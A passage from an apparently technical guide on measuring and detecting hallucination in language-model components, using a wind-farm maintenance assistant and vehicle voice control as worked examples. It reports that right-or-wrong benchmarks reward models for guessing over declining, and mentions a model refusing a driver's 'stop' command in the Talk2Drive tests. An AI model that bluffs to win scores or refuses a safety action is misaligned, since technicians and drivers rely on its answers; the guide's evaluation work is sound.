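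Paying people to check the biographies cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. For each group of biographies, its best variant came within two percentage points of the human score. Scores can be this close even when individual verdicts are wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. ChatGPT was better at checking individual facts, but it mostly erred by accepting unsupported ones, so its totals came out too high. A team that needs to find four dangerous answers among 200 cannot rely on errors cancelling out.

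Later metrics keep the basic design but change how claims are extracted or checked. SAFE looks up each fact with a web search, so it can cover subjects beyond one encyclopedia (*ElementCheck*, 2026). It also discards facts that it classifies as irrelevant to the question. *VERISCORE* (2024) found that this filter removes some claims that should have been checked, and that FActScore and SAFE both extract everything in a text, including statements that nobody could verify. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims. *VeriFastScore* (2025) combines extraction and checking in a single model call to save time.

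VeriScore also tries to penalise answers that say too little. As *Only Say What You Know* (2026) sets out the method, a response with S supported claims out of |A| gets

precision P = S / |A|

and a recall that depends on K, the number of correct claims that an answer in that field should contain. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR / (P + R). K is the median count across the models under test. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) gives the recall as R = S / K and objects that K does not reflect how many claims a complete answer needs, and that the recall can even exceed 1.

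The objection is stronger still for a safety procedure. If K is 5 and an answer contains six supported claims, its recall is 1.2, even if none of the six is the step that releases the hydraulic pressure. The wind farm therefore needs a list of required steps for each procedure, taken from the manual, and a separate figure:

omission rate = required items missing from the answers / required items in the reference

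An answer with five of the six steps then has an omission rate of 17%. This rate still depends on the list, so if the manual lacks a step, neither the answer nor the metric will show that it is missing.

Splitting can also go wrong, though it seems to be the more dependable half of the process. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims a model had extracted from 15 responses. One claim misstated the response, and 13 made no sense without the surrounding text. People agree less on what counts as a good split. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) had three specialists judge claims on five qualities, and all three gave the same verdict in 74% to 93% of cases, depending on the quality. "Isolate the turbine and lock the switch" could be one claim or two, and the choice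 changes the denominator of every claim-based rate.

### Entailment classifiers and their threshold

An entailment classifier is a model that estimates whether a source implies a statement. A well-known example is the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), built by Vectara, a company that sells retrieval and hallucination-detection software. HHEM scores a text from 0 (unsupported) to 1 (fully supported), and a text below 0.5 counts as hallucinated.

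The model card for an early version includes some scored examples. For the source "Mark Wahlberg was a fan of Manny", the claim "Manny was a fan of Mark Wahlberg" scores close to zero, a clear improvement on word overlap, since the two sentences share every word. For the source "A man walks into a bar and buys a drink", the claim "A bloke swigs alcohol at a pub" scores 0.61, which is a pass, although the source does not mention alcohol or say that the man drank anything. Such a gap hardly matters in a casual summary, but it matters in a maintenance log, where "the technician fetched the lock" does not support "the technician fitted the lock".

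Vectara uses a newer HHEM for its public ranking of language models. Each model summarises more than 7,700 articles, HHEM scores every summary, and the hallucination rate is

summaries scoring below 0.5 / articles that the model summarised

Vectara's hallucination rate is the share of outputs containing any hallucination. A summary with one invented date counts the same as one with ten invented events. Refusals do not count as hallucinations, so Vectara also publishes the share of articles each model answered.

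The 0.5 threshold does not mean that half of the texts with that score are hallucinated. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* compares the company's free classifier with its paid one on summaries that people had already labelled. On one collection, the free version caught at most 38% of the hallucinated summaries, while the paid version caught at least 76%. The median hallucinated summary scored 0.64 or higher on the free version, well above the threshold. Vectara has a commercial interest in this result, but it also reports frankly how its own widely used model can fail. If the wind farm used a classifier that caught 38% of the 24 hallucinated answers and raised no false alarms, it would find nine and report a rate of 4.5% instead of 12%.

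Raising the threshold would catch more hallucinations but also flag more good answers. OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* notes that users can tune the threshold to their application. For the assistant, the engineers would have to tune it on labelled answers about turbines, then freeze the setting before the real test.

Long manuals cause a further problem because many classifiers can process only a few pages at once. A common solution is to search the source for the passages most similar to a claim, score the claim against each passage and keep the highest score. One supporting passage is then enough for the claim to pass. If the source includes both the old and current revisions of the manual, a torque value from the old revision passes even though the current one contradicts it.

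### How well current metrics agree with people

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compares classifiers and language-model judges on four collections of human-labeled summaries. It reports balanced accuracy, which averages the share of hallucinated summaries that a method flags and the share of clean summaries that it passes, so guessing scores 50%. The best method overall, a GPT-4o judge with a carefully written prompt, averaged 77.4%. The free version of HHEM averaged 65.8% when it read whole summaries and 67.1% when it checked them claim by claim.

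No method exceeded 69% on FaithBench, the hardest of the four collections. Its creators had selected articles on which automatic methods disagreed, so a team should expect a higher figure on everyday text. Tamber and colleagues, several of whom worked at Vectara, then raised balanced accuracy to 84% by showing the judge nine other summaries of the same article with people's notes on their errors. The judge still passed 74 of the 396 summaries that people had marked as hallucinated. The method also needs human notes on each source document, which might be practical for the wind farm, where the same few manuals come up repeatedly.

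Results vary just as much between tasks. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested six types of metric on dialogue and question answering, and only a GPT-4 judge agreed consistently with human labels. One trained classifier did well on the dialogue collection it suited but worse than chance on another. The metrics correlated weakly with each other, so two teams using different metrics on the same component could disagree about whether an update had helped.

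Kulkarni and colleagues also found two metrics that looked accurate on some collections only because most of the answers there were hallucinated and the metrics labelled every answer that way. At the wind farm, few answers are dangerous, so a checker that passed every answer would classify 98% of them correctly but miss all four dangerous ones. Engineers should therefore ask what share of dangerous answers a checker catches, rather than how accurate it is overall.

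Rewording a summary can change its score even when the meaning stays the same. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) rewrote summaries in seven ways that kept the meaning, such as swapping in synonyms or rephrasing a statement as a negation. A sound metric should give the same score before and after. All six metrics tested shifted to some degree, and several had problems with negation. Manuals contain many negations, and an assistant may well rephrase "do not open the cover until the gauge reads zero" as "open the cover only when the gauge reads zero", which means much the same.

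The judge models in these comparisons date from early 2025 or earlier. Today's models may well agree with people more closely, but a team would have to confirm that with its own experts on its own answers.

### Objects in a photograph

Some components describe images, and there the reference is a list of what the image contains. CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018), comes in two versions:

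CHAIR-i = mentioned objects that are not in the image / all mentioned objects

CHAIR-s = sentences with at least one such object / all sentences

Suppose the wind farm's assistant could also describe photographs, and in one sentence it reports a ladder, a harness, a warning tag and a padlock on the main switch. If the padlock is not there, CHAIR-i is 1/4, or 25%, and CHAIR-s is 100%. The padlock is also the object that would convince a technician that the machine is safe to enter.

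CHAIR can count only objects on a fixed list. The original list has 80 everyday categories and doesn't include padlocks, so a team would have to write its own list. CHAIR also doesn't penalize leaving out a plainly visible oil leak.

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces POPE, which replaces free description with yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a padlock in the image?" Half of the questions are about objects that are present and half are about absent ones. The hardest absent objects are those that usually appear alongside something in the picture, since a model trained on many images of switches with padlocks may answer "yes" when the padlock is missing. The results include accuracy, precision, recall and the share of "yes" answers, which shows whether a model answers "yes" regardless of the image. Questions about present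 objects also test for omissions, but only of objects that somebody thought to ask about. These questions don't test an object's state, such as whether the padlock is closed.

AMBER, a later benchmark from 2023, adds questions about attributes and relations. It also measures coverage, the share of the listed objects that a description mentions. Errors in the labels remain a problem. In *RePOPE* (2025), Neuhaus and Hein re-labelled POPE's images and found errors in the original annotations. Correcting them notably changed the ranking of models.

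### Plans, tool calls and code

When a component's output is meant for a machine, software can do part of the checking with certainty. Imagine that the assistant fetches torques by calling a function with a bolt number. A program can confirm that the function exists, that the number has the right format and that the parts register contains such a bolt. The corresponding metric is

invalid-call rate = calls that fail a check / all calls

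Plans also need a check that each step is possible in the state left by the earlier steps. A single invalid step can make a plan fail, so the error rate per plan is higher than the error rate per step. If each step independently has a 1% chance of being invalid, about 10% of ten-step plans contain at least one invalid step.

These checks do not depend on anyone's judgement, but they can still pass wrong outputs. They accept a call with the number of a bolt that exists but is the wrong one. They also accept a plan that leaves out the isolation step, if the robot is physically able to open the cover without it. If the parts register is outdated, the checks reject new bolts and accept withdrawn ones.

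Pavel, Zolfaghari and colleagues encountered this limit in a case study on cars in *Hallucination in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025). They asked ten models to write a program that turns off the windscreen wipers when the bonnet is open. A correct program needs two entries from a public catalogue of vehicle signals, one that reports whether the bonnet is open and one that sets the wiper mode. Over several rounds, the researchers ran the programs and returned the error messages to the model for repair.

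With a one-line prompt, the three strongest models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Codex) all invented signals that are not in the catalogue. A mechanical check against the catalogue would catch every one. When the researchers added a list of 20 real signals to the prompt, the models stopped inventing signals but picked the wrong real one, whose full name differs from the right one only by the extra word "System". The same check would miss this error. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 reached a correct solution only when the prompt also contained a half-finished program, GPT-4o after two repairs and GPT-4.1 after one. Codex never reached a correct solution, and the seven smaller models produced nothing sensible.

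This study's scoring shows how a weighted error count can hide a program's failure. Each program started at 1.0 and lost 0.2 for a compilation or runtime error and 0.1 for using a signal wrongly. One of Codex's programs scored 0.9 even though it failed completely at its only task, leaving the wipers running with the bonnet open.

These scores come from one task and from models that newer ones have overtaken, so they are weak evidence of today's failure rates. The model is also used during development, so an engineer can compile, review and test its code before the car is on the road. A hallucination that gets past these checks becomes an ordinary bug in the finished software. The number of invalid references per program therefore measures the development process, and the safety of the finished car depends on which errors remain after testing.

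*A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) lists several metrics for testing how code behaves. The most popular is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes a set of tests. It suits a programmer who can try several versions and keep the best, but it is badly misleading for a component that acts on its first output. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of passing, pass@5 is 97%, even though the first attempt fails half the time. A test suite is also a reference with its own omissions, so the wipers' failure stays hidden if nobody wrote a test for an open bonnet.

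### Which rate a safety engineer needs

For the wind farm, the safety engineer needs the 2% figure because it is the share of demands that end in a dangerous failure. If the 200 questions resemble the 10,000 that technicians ask in a year, the assistant would give about 200 dangerous answers a year. Four failures are too few to estimate that number precisely, and not every dangerous answer injures somebody. The engineer also needs the omission rate for any missing warnings that the hazard analysis finds can lead to harm.

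A developer comparing two prompts may prefer the rate per claim (3%), because a change shows up sooner in 30 errors than in four. The rate per answer (12%) indicates how many answers a reviewer would have to correct. But neither can replace the dangerous rate, since 20 of the 24 flawed answers contained nothing dangerous, and another assistant might have half as many flawed answers and twice as many dangerous ones.

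Converting a rate per claim into a rate per answer also requires more information. If each of the 200 answers contains five claims, 30 unsupported claims could fall in as few as six answers or as many as 30, which is anything from 3% to 15%. Longer answers are also more likely to contain an error. At the same 3% per claim, with independent errors, 14% of five-claim answers would contain an error, compared with 66% of answers with 35 claims, about the length of ChatGPT's biographies in the FActScore study. A supplier could also halve the claim rate by having the assistant add five true but trivial statements to every answer, but the technicians would still receive just as many dangerous answers.

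The FActScore results show how much the choice of denominator changes the score in real data. For an average ChatGPT prompt, the outcome was 50.0% supported facts, 27.5% unsupported facts, 8.3% irrelevant facts and 14.2% abstention. The published score of 58.3% leaves abstentions out of the denominator but keeps irrelevant facts in. The score would be 64.5% with both left out and 50.0% with both included.

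The average can be calculated in two ways. Min and colleagues score each text and then average the scores, whereas *OpenFActScore* (2025) describes the same measure as all supported facts divided by all facts. Suppose one answer contains a single wrong claim and another contains nine correct claims. Averaging the two answers' scores gives 50%, while pooling the claims gives 90%.

Two rates calculated with the same formula may not be comparable. When Vectara replaced its 1,000 test articles with a larger set of longer and harder ones, the leading models' hallucination rates rose sharply, though the models had not become worse. The grader can also differ. *Only Say What You Know* runs VeriScore with GPT-5, while VeriFastScore uses a much smaller model trained for the purpose. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports that researchers have not used a common set-up, with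 common benchmarks and a reliable metric, to test methods for improving factuality.

Suppose one supplier offers the wind farm an assistant for which 3% of claims are unsupported, and another offers one for which 5% of answers contain hallucinations. With five claims per answer, the second assistant's rate per claim could be from 1% to 5%, so it might be better or worse than the first. The engineers should ask both suppliers for the raw counts and the labelled answers, or run both assistants on the same 200 questions and count the dangerous answers themselves.

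## Scoring components that may decline to answer

The wind farm's assistant answered all 200 questions in the last test, but in real use it may also reply that the manuals do not cover a question. Scoring by error rate alone gives too much credit for that reply, since an assistant that declined all 200 questions would make no errors but would be useless. Most tests of language models give too little credit for declining, because they score both "I don't know" and a wrong answer as zero.

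### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

In a 2025 paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, Kalai and colleagues give a short proof that a model's error rate is at least about twice its sorting error rate. The proof is based on the two ways the sorter can go wrong.

The sorter accepts an error only when the model assigns that error a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test mixture, so accepted errors add at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the sorting error rate.

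The sorter may also reject valid statements. Suppose the rejected ones make up 30% of the training distribution, and so 15% of the mixture. If the model is well calibrated at the sorter's cut-off, it also assigns about 30% probability to statements that the sorter rejects. Very little of this can go to valid statements, because they are few compared with the errors and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Nearly all of the 30% must therefore go to errors, which is again about twice the 15% that the rejected valid statements add to the sorting error rate.

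Pretraining tends to produce this calibration. If the model gave the accepted statements too much or too little total probability, scaling their probabilities by a single factor would improve its fit to the training text, so training usually removes the mismatch. A pretrained model that never erred on facts it cannot tell from falsehoods would have to be badly calibrated.

*Innovation* (2026) notes that in an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, a "fact" is any statement that the document distribution contains. A withdrawn torque value would count as a fact if the distribution included an old manual that listed it.

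Later training could teach a model to decline when it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Under right-or-wrong scoring, a correct answer gets one point and anything else, including declining, gets zero. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average (1/365 for a random guess at a birthday), so guessing scores higher on average than declining whenever p is above zero.

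Suppose one model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and declines to answer the rest, for a score of 70%. A second model answers the same 700 correctly, guesses at the other 300 and gets 60 of them right, for a score of 76%. The second model ranks higher, although it gave 240 wrong answers and the first gave none.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point rubric that may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer containing a hallucination. They conclude that adding a few hallucination tests will not change much while the main benchmarks keep rewarding guesses. Their argument is about incentives, and they do not measure how much of today's hallucination comes from them. OpenAI says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations.

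The argument still applies to a component that retrieves documents, because right-or-wrong scoring rewards a guess whenever the search fails to find the right page. A wind farm that chose its assistant by accuracy alone could therefore end up with the one that guesses most.

### The price of a wrong answer

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to charge for errors and to state the charge in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs k points. The expected score for an answer with probability p of being right is

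p − (1 − p)k

This is above zero only if p > k/(1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence threshold t, set k/(1 + k) equal to t and solve for k:

k = t/(1 − t)

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1 |

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling a model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A threshold of 0 gives ordinary right-or-wrong scoring, because wrong answers lose nothing. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so a model that is 80% sure of a torque value should decline. The paper lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.

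Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, used in entrance exams such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. The newer part of the proposal is to tell the model the threshold with every question. If the threshold is hidden, a cautious model does better under some penalties and a bold one under others, so the ranking depends on a penalty that neither model could take into account. Stating the threshold makes it possible for one model to be best at every threshold, by adjusting when it answers.

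Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty would reflect the real-world harm an error does, but they call this impractical because the harm differs between problems, applications and groups of users. That is true for a general benchmark, but the wind farm has one application and one group of users. It also needs a hazard analysis anyway, so its engineers can set a threshold for questions about torques and a lower one for questions about forms. Santosh Vempala, a co-author of the OpenAI paper, likewise said in a talk on it that the target could change with the context.

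The scheme still has only three outcomes, which Kalai and colleagues call a "false trichotomy". It penalises a torque value that is off by 5 newton-metres as heavily as one that is off by 90. It also has no separate outcome for hedged answers, answers that omit a doubtful detail or requests for clarification, so the team's failure specification has to define how to score them.

### Coverage and selective risk

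Two rates describe a component that sometimes declines:

coverage = questions answered / all questions

selective risk = wrong answers / questions answered

Multiplying coverage by selective risk gives the share of all questions that end in a wrong answer. An assistant with 80% coverage and a selective risk of 5% gives a wrong answer to 4% of all questions.

Neither selective risk nor coverage means much alone, because a supplier can reach a very low selective risk by having the component answer only the easiest questions, and full coverage by having it answer everything. Two components are better compared at the same coverage, or by their whole risk–coverage curves, which show how selective risk changes as a component answers more questions. Selective risk falls with coverage if the component's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, but stays the same if confidence is unrelated to accuracy,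 because declining more questions then removes right and wrong answers in equal proportion.

If the manuals cover only 170 of the 200 questions, an assistant that follows its specification perfectly answers only those 170, so its coverage is 85%. The engineers should therefore calculate coverage on the 170 answerable questions and report separately how often the assistant answers any of the other 30.

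A component earns a positive total score at threshold t exactly when its selective risk is below 1 − t, which is 10% for t = 0.9. If its selective risk is above that level, it would have scored better by never answering.

Kalai and colleagues use the term behavioural calibration for a model that answers when its chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold and otherwise declines. Engineers can audit this by running the same questions at several thresholds, without asking the model for a numerical confidence. Suppose the assistant answers 700 of 1,000 questions when told to use a threshold of 0.9, and 40 of the answers are wrong. At 0.75 it gives the same 700 answers and 100 more, of which 20 are wrong. The extra answers are right 80% of the time, which is within the 75% to 90% range that behavioural calibration requires. If only 50 of the 100 had been right, the overall selective risk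 at 0.75 would have been 11%, well below the limit of 25%, but the assistant would have been overconfident on the questions it answered only at the lower threshold.

The audit matters because training after pretraining can damage calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Estimating confidence while a system is running is a separate problem.

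### AA-Omniscience and its "hallucination rate"

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, created the most prominent current benchmark that separates wrong answers from declined ones. When it launched the benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2025) criticized incentives much as Kalai and colleagues had, and reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate on a difficult question than to answer it correctly.

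According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current test has 3,000 open-answer questions, most of which are private. Topics include law, health, business and engineering. Each model attempts each question once, without tools. In October 2026, the company replaced questions that had become too easy and corrected ambiguous ones, so scores from before and after the change are not comparable (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

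Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted)

Because the denominator excludes correct answers, the rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it fails to answer correctly. This can differ greatly from the share of all questions that the model gets wrong. Three hypothetical models, each given 1,000 questions, illustrate the difference.

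| | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct / wrong / declined | 700 / 250 / 50 | 600 / 100 / 300 | 950 / 40 / 10 |
| "Hallucination rate" | 250/300 = 83% | 100/400 = 25% | 40/50 = 80% |
| Wrong answers / all questions | 25% | 10% | 4% |
| Coverage | 95% | 70% | 99% |
| Selective risk | 26% | 14% | 4% |
| Total score at t = 0.9 | −1,550 | −300 | +590 |

Models X and Z have almost the same hallucination rate, but X gives six times as many wrong answers. Model Y has by far the lowest rate, but at t = 0.9 it scores worse than a model that declines every question. Only Z scores above zero, because only Z has a selective risk below 10%.

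The rate can also rise when a model improves. If Y learned the answers to 200 of the questions it now declines, it would still give 100 wrong answers, but its hallucination rate would double from 25% to 50%. Conversely, a model that knows almost nothing can get a very low rate by declining to answer. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A partial answer, such as "between 400 and 600 newton-metres", would lower the rate as much as a refusal.

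Still, the hallucination rate can indicate, as the share of wrong answers does not, how a component may perform on questions unlike those in the test. Suppose the wind farm buys new turbines and the questions become so hard that Y and Z each fail to answer 500 of 1,000 correctly. If their hallucination rates stayed the same, Y would give 125 wrong answers and Z would give 400. The rates can't be relied on to stay the same, but Z's 80% is a warning that it may give many wrong answers when the questions change.

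The real models show the same pattern. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) reports the results for two Gemini models and Claude Opus 5.5, and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 17 November 2026) reports the GPT-6.2 figure. The figure for Claude Fable 5.2, which now has the highest accuracy, is from the benchmark's own page. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is threshold scoring at t = 0.5. Values marked "≈" are calculated from the published ones.

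| Model (effort setting) | Correct | "Hallucination rate" | Net score | Wrong / all questions | Score per 100 questions at t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | ≈57% | 67 | ≈12% | ≈−29 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | Below Fable 5.2 only | 59% | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | ≈65% | 50% | 48 | ≈17% | ≈−90 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | 54 | ≈5% | ≈+16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | 46 | ≈2% | ≈+29 |

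GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy lies between those of Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, so it must get roughly 12% to 20% of all questions wrong. Its 59% is therefore not the share of all questions it answers wrongly.

The ranking of the other four depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Fable 5.2 has the best net score and keeps its lead until the penalty reaches about three points, which corresponds to a threshold of about 0.75. At a threshold of 0.9, Gemini 4 Argon leads because it seldom guesses, although it answers the fewest questions correctly of the four. These scores are only a rough guide to how the models would do under such a rule, because the calculation applies the penalty after the models have answered. A model told the penalty in advance might decline more often.

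The rate depends on the effort setting as well as the model. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort, which allows it more reasoning before it answers. An engineer who takes a rate from a leaderboard has to check that the component runs at the same setting. The test also allows no tools, so its results are a poor guide to how an assistant performs when it is given the right page of the manual.

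Suppliers may also use the term "hallucination rate" for different measures. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and later that day changed it to 2%. Artificial Analysis puts the same model's rate at 50%. Figures this far apart are very unlikely to come from the same measure.

### When declining is dangerous

Declining to answer can count as good or bad behaviour depending on the test. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform with more than 40 tests of model safety and security. When a model replies that it lacks the information, the reply passes the platform's hallucination tests but fails its tests for excessive refusal. This scoring is reasonable for a general report on a model, but a safety engineer needs to know what happens to people after the component declines.

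Threshold scoring already contains a charge for declining, though the points hide it. Measured from the best outcome, a correct answer costs nothing, declining costs the 1 point that a correct answer would have earned, and a wrong answer costs 1 + t/(1 − t), which equals 1/(1 − t). Choosing t = 0.9 therefore amounts to judging that a wrong answer is ten times as bad as declining. An engineer can start from that judgement instead. If declining costs A and a wrong answer costs W, answering is better when (1 − p)W < A, so

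t = 1 − A/W

When a technician in the office asks for a torque setting, declining means spending a few minutes with the manual, while a wrong answer may shear a bolt, so A/W is tiny and the threshold is close to 1. If a colleague is trapped in the turbine and the technician asks how to release the brake, declining may be half as bad as a wrong answer, which puts the threshold at 0.5. If declining is as bad as a wrong answer, the threshold is 0 and the component should always give its best answer.

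In vehicle control, the penalty depends on the command. Suppose a voice-control component estimates a 60% probability that it has understood the driver. On an invented scale, the penalty is 100 for a wrong turn and 1 for asking the driver to repeat a request to turn. Turning has an expected penalty of 0.4 × 100 = 40, so the component should ask. If the command seems to be "stop", the penalty is 100 for missing a real command to stop and 10 for stopping needlessly on a quiet road. The expected penalty is 0.4 × 10 = 4 for stopping and 0.6 × 100 = 60 for carrying on, so the component should stop. On a motorway, the penalty for a needless stop could be far higher, and the engineers would have to recalculate.

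A component that refuses a command to stop, as one model did in the Talk2Drive tests, has failed in the same way as the stuck switch on the blade's cover, because the safety action did not happen. A score that treats every refusal as harmless can therefore favour the more dangerous component. Suppose two voice controllers each receive 1,000 commands, 20 of which are "stop". Every wrong action and every refused "stop" is dangerous, but other refusals are harmless.

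| | Controller P | Controller Q |
|---|---|---|
| Correct / wrong / declined | 965 / 5 / 30 | 982 / 8 / 10 |
| Refused "stop" commands | 10 | 0 |
| "Hallucination rate" | 14% | 44% |
| Score at t = 0.9, refusals free | 920 | 910 |
| Score at t = 0.9, refused stops charged as errors | 830 | 910 |
| Dangerous failures / all commands | 1.5% | 0.8% |

P scores better on the hallucination rate and the ordinary threshold score, although it declines to answer half of all "stop" commands. Counting each of these refusals as an error reverses the ranking. The engineers should also report the refusal rate for "stop" separately, because the overall coverage of 97% hides it. A reply that arrives too late to act on should count as a refusal, even if it is correct.

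The penalty for abstaining also depends on the rest of the system. When a driver says "stop" and the language model declines to answer, the refusal may do almost no harm if a simple keyword detector brakes the car. Without such a fallback, someone may die. The team therefore has to specify what happens after an abstention before it can set the penalty, and it has to test that fallback along with the model.

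## Measuring detectors that run alongside the component

An engineer who tests the wind farm's assistant can look up the correct torque and compare it with the assistant's answer. When a technician asks the same question at a turbine, nobody has looked up the correct value, so a detector has to assess the answer without it, in a few seconds at most. It computes a score for how likely the answer is to be wrong. If the score reaches a chosen threshold, the software withholds the answer and sends the technician to the manual or a supervisor.

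### How the main detectors work

A company that rents a model cannot use detectors that need access to the model's internals. The classification society DNV, in *A Practical Guide to Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, distinguishes black-box methods, which use only inputs and outputs; grey-box methods, which also use data such as token probabilities; and white-box methods, which need full access to the model.

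| Detector | What it uses | Access | Extra work per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The probability of each token in the answer | Grey-box | Almost none |
| SelfCheckGPT | Agreement among repeated answers | Black-box | Several more answers, then comparisons |
| Semantic entropy | The spread of meanings among repeated answers | Black-box or grey-box | Several more answers, then comparisons |
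| Probe | The model's internal states | White-box | Little, once trained on labelled answers |
| Document check | The answer and the retrieved passages | Black-box | A comparison for each claim |

Token probabilities are the cheapest signal, since the model computes them anyway. Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUGUARD*, give the usual score for an answer of T tokens:

U = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token | question and all earlier tokens)

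A high U means that the model assigned low probability to its own wording. But because U is an average, it can be low even when an important token is uncertain. Suppose a ten-token answer has nine tokens with probability 0.99 and a torque value with probability 0.5. Its U is 0.078. An answer in which every token has probability 0.92 has a U of 0.083 and looks riskier, although the torque value in the first answer is much less certain. Reading the probability of the number alone would help. However, a low token probability may only mean that the model split probability between equivalent wordings, such as "450 Nm" and "450 newton-metres".

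SelfCheckGPT (Manakul and colleagues, 2023) compares whole answers. The version used in *LLMs Can Check Their Own Results to Mitigate Hallucinations* (Mahawatta Dona, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2024) asks the same question several times and splits the first answer into sentences. A language model then checks each sentence against each of the other answers and outputs yes if that answer supports the sentence and no if it doesn't. Sentences with little support count as likely hallucinations. The method assumes that a model that has learned a fact will keep giving the same answer.

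Semantic entropy turns the same idea into a single number. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample about ten answers and group them by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, so "450 Nm" and "Use 450 newton-metres" count as one. If a share p of the answers falls into each group, then

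H = −Σ p log p

*HalluScan* (2026) divides H by the logarithm of the number of samples, which puts the score between 0 and 1. Suppose the assistant answers a torque question ten times, with seven answers of 450, two of 540 and one of 500. Then, with natural logarithms,

H = −(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

and the scaled score is 0.80/2.30 = 0.35. Ten different answers would score 1, and ten identical ones would score 0, whether they all gave 450 or all gave 540.

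This version counts answers, so it needs only black-box access. The original weights each group by the probabilities of its answers, and Farquhar and colleagues found that the two perform about equally well. The grouping step can cause false alarms. In one of their examples, some answers gave the launch date of a television service as 1998 and others as 1 October 1998. The software treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer.

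Probes are small classifiers that read a model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Engineers train a probe by collecting answers that people have labelled right or wrong, recording the hidden states for each, and fitting a classifier to them. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) found that SAPLMA, a well-known probe, added 111 milliseconds per prompt, whereas the version of SelfCheckGPT they tested needs ten more runs of the model.

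A company without white-box access can still use a probe by feeding the finished answer to a second, open model (the observer) and reading the observer's hidden states. *Grounding Probes* (2026) takes this approach. The probe works only with the observer it was trained on, but switching takes under an hour of computing for each new observer, plus some one-off tuning if the new model's design is unfamiliar.

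A document check compares each claim with the retrieved passages, using an entailment classifier or a language-model judge. It can catch a wrong torque value even when the model repeats it every time, because the value contradicts the page. It can miss the error if the page is outdated. The judge needs testing too, because one small model with an untuned prompt did worse than guessing in *Grounding Probes*.

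### From a score to a decision

Some detectors report a confidence. DNV describes such a detector as calibrated if answers with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. To compute the expected calibration error, engineers sort answers into bands by confidence and find the gap in each band between the average confidence and the share of right answers. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. If a band averages 90% confidence and 70 of its 100 answers are right, its gap is 20 percentage points.

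*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan et al., 2026) reports errors of 0.52 to 0.72 for LLaDA, a model that fills in its answer over many steps instead of writing it from left to right. LLaDA's average confidence was about 95% for both right and wrong answers.

A detector can have a perfect calibration score without being useful. At the wind farm, where 2% of answers are dangerous, a detector that reported 98% confidence in every answer would have a calibration error of zero but could not distinguish the dangerous answers from the others.

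A detector's area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. In tests by Farquhar and colleagues, semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.790 over 30 combinations of tasks and models, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings and 0.687 for a probe.

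Most research on detectors reports the AUC, which needs no threshold. A detector in service does need one, because it receives one answer at a time and the software has to release or withhold it. Two further figures describe what happens at that threshold:

sensitivity = dangerous answers flagged / all dangerous answers

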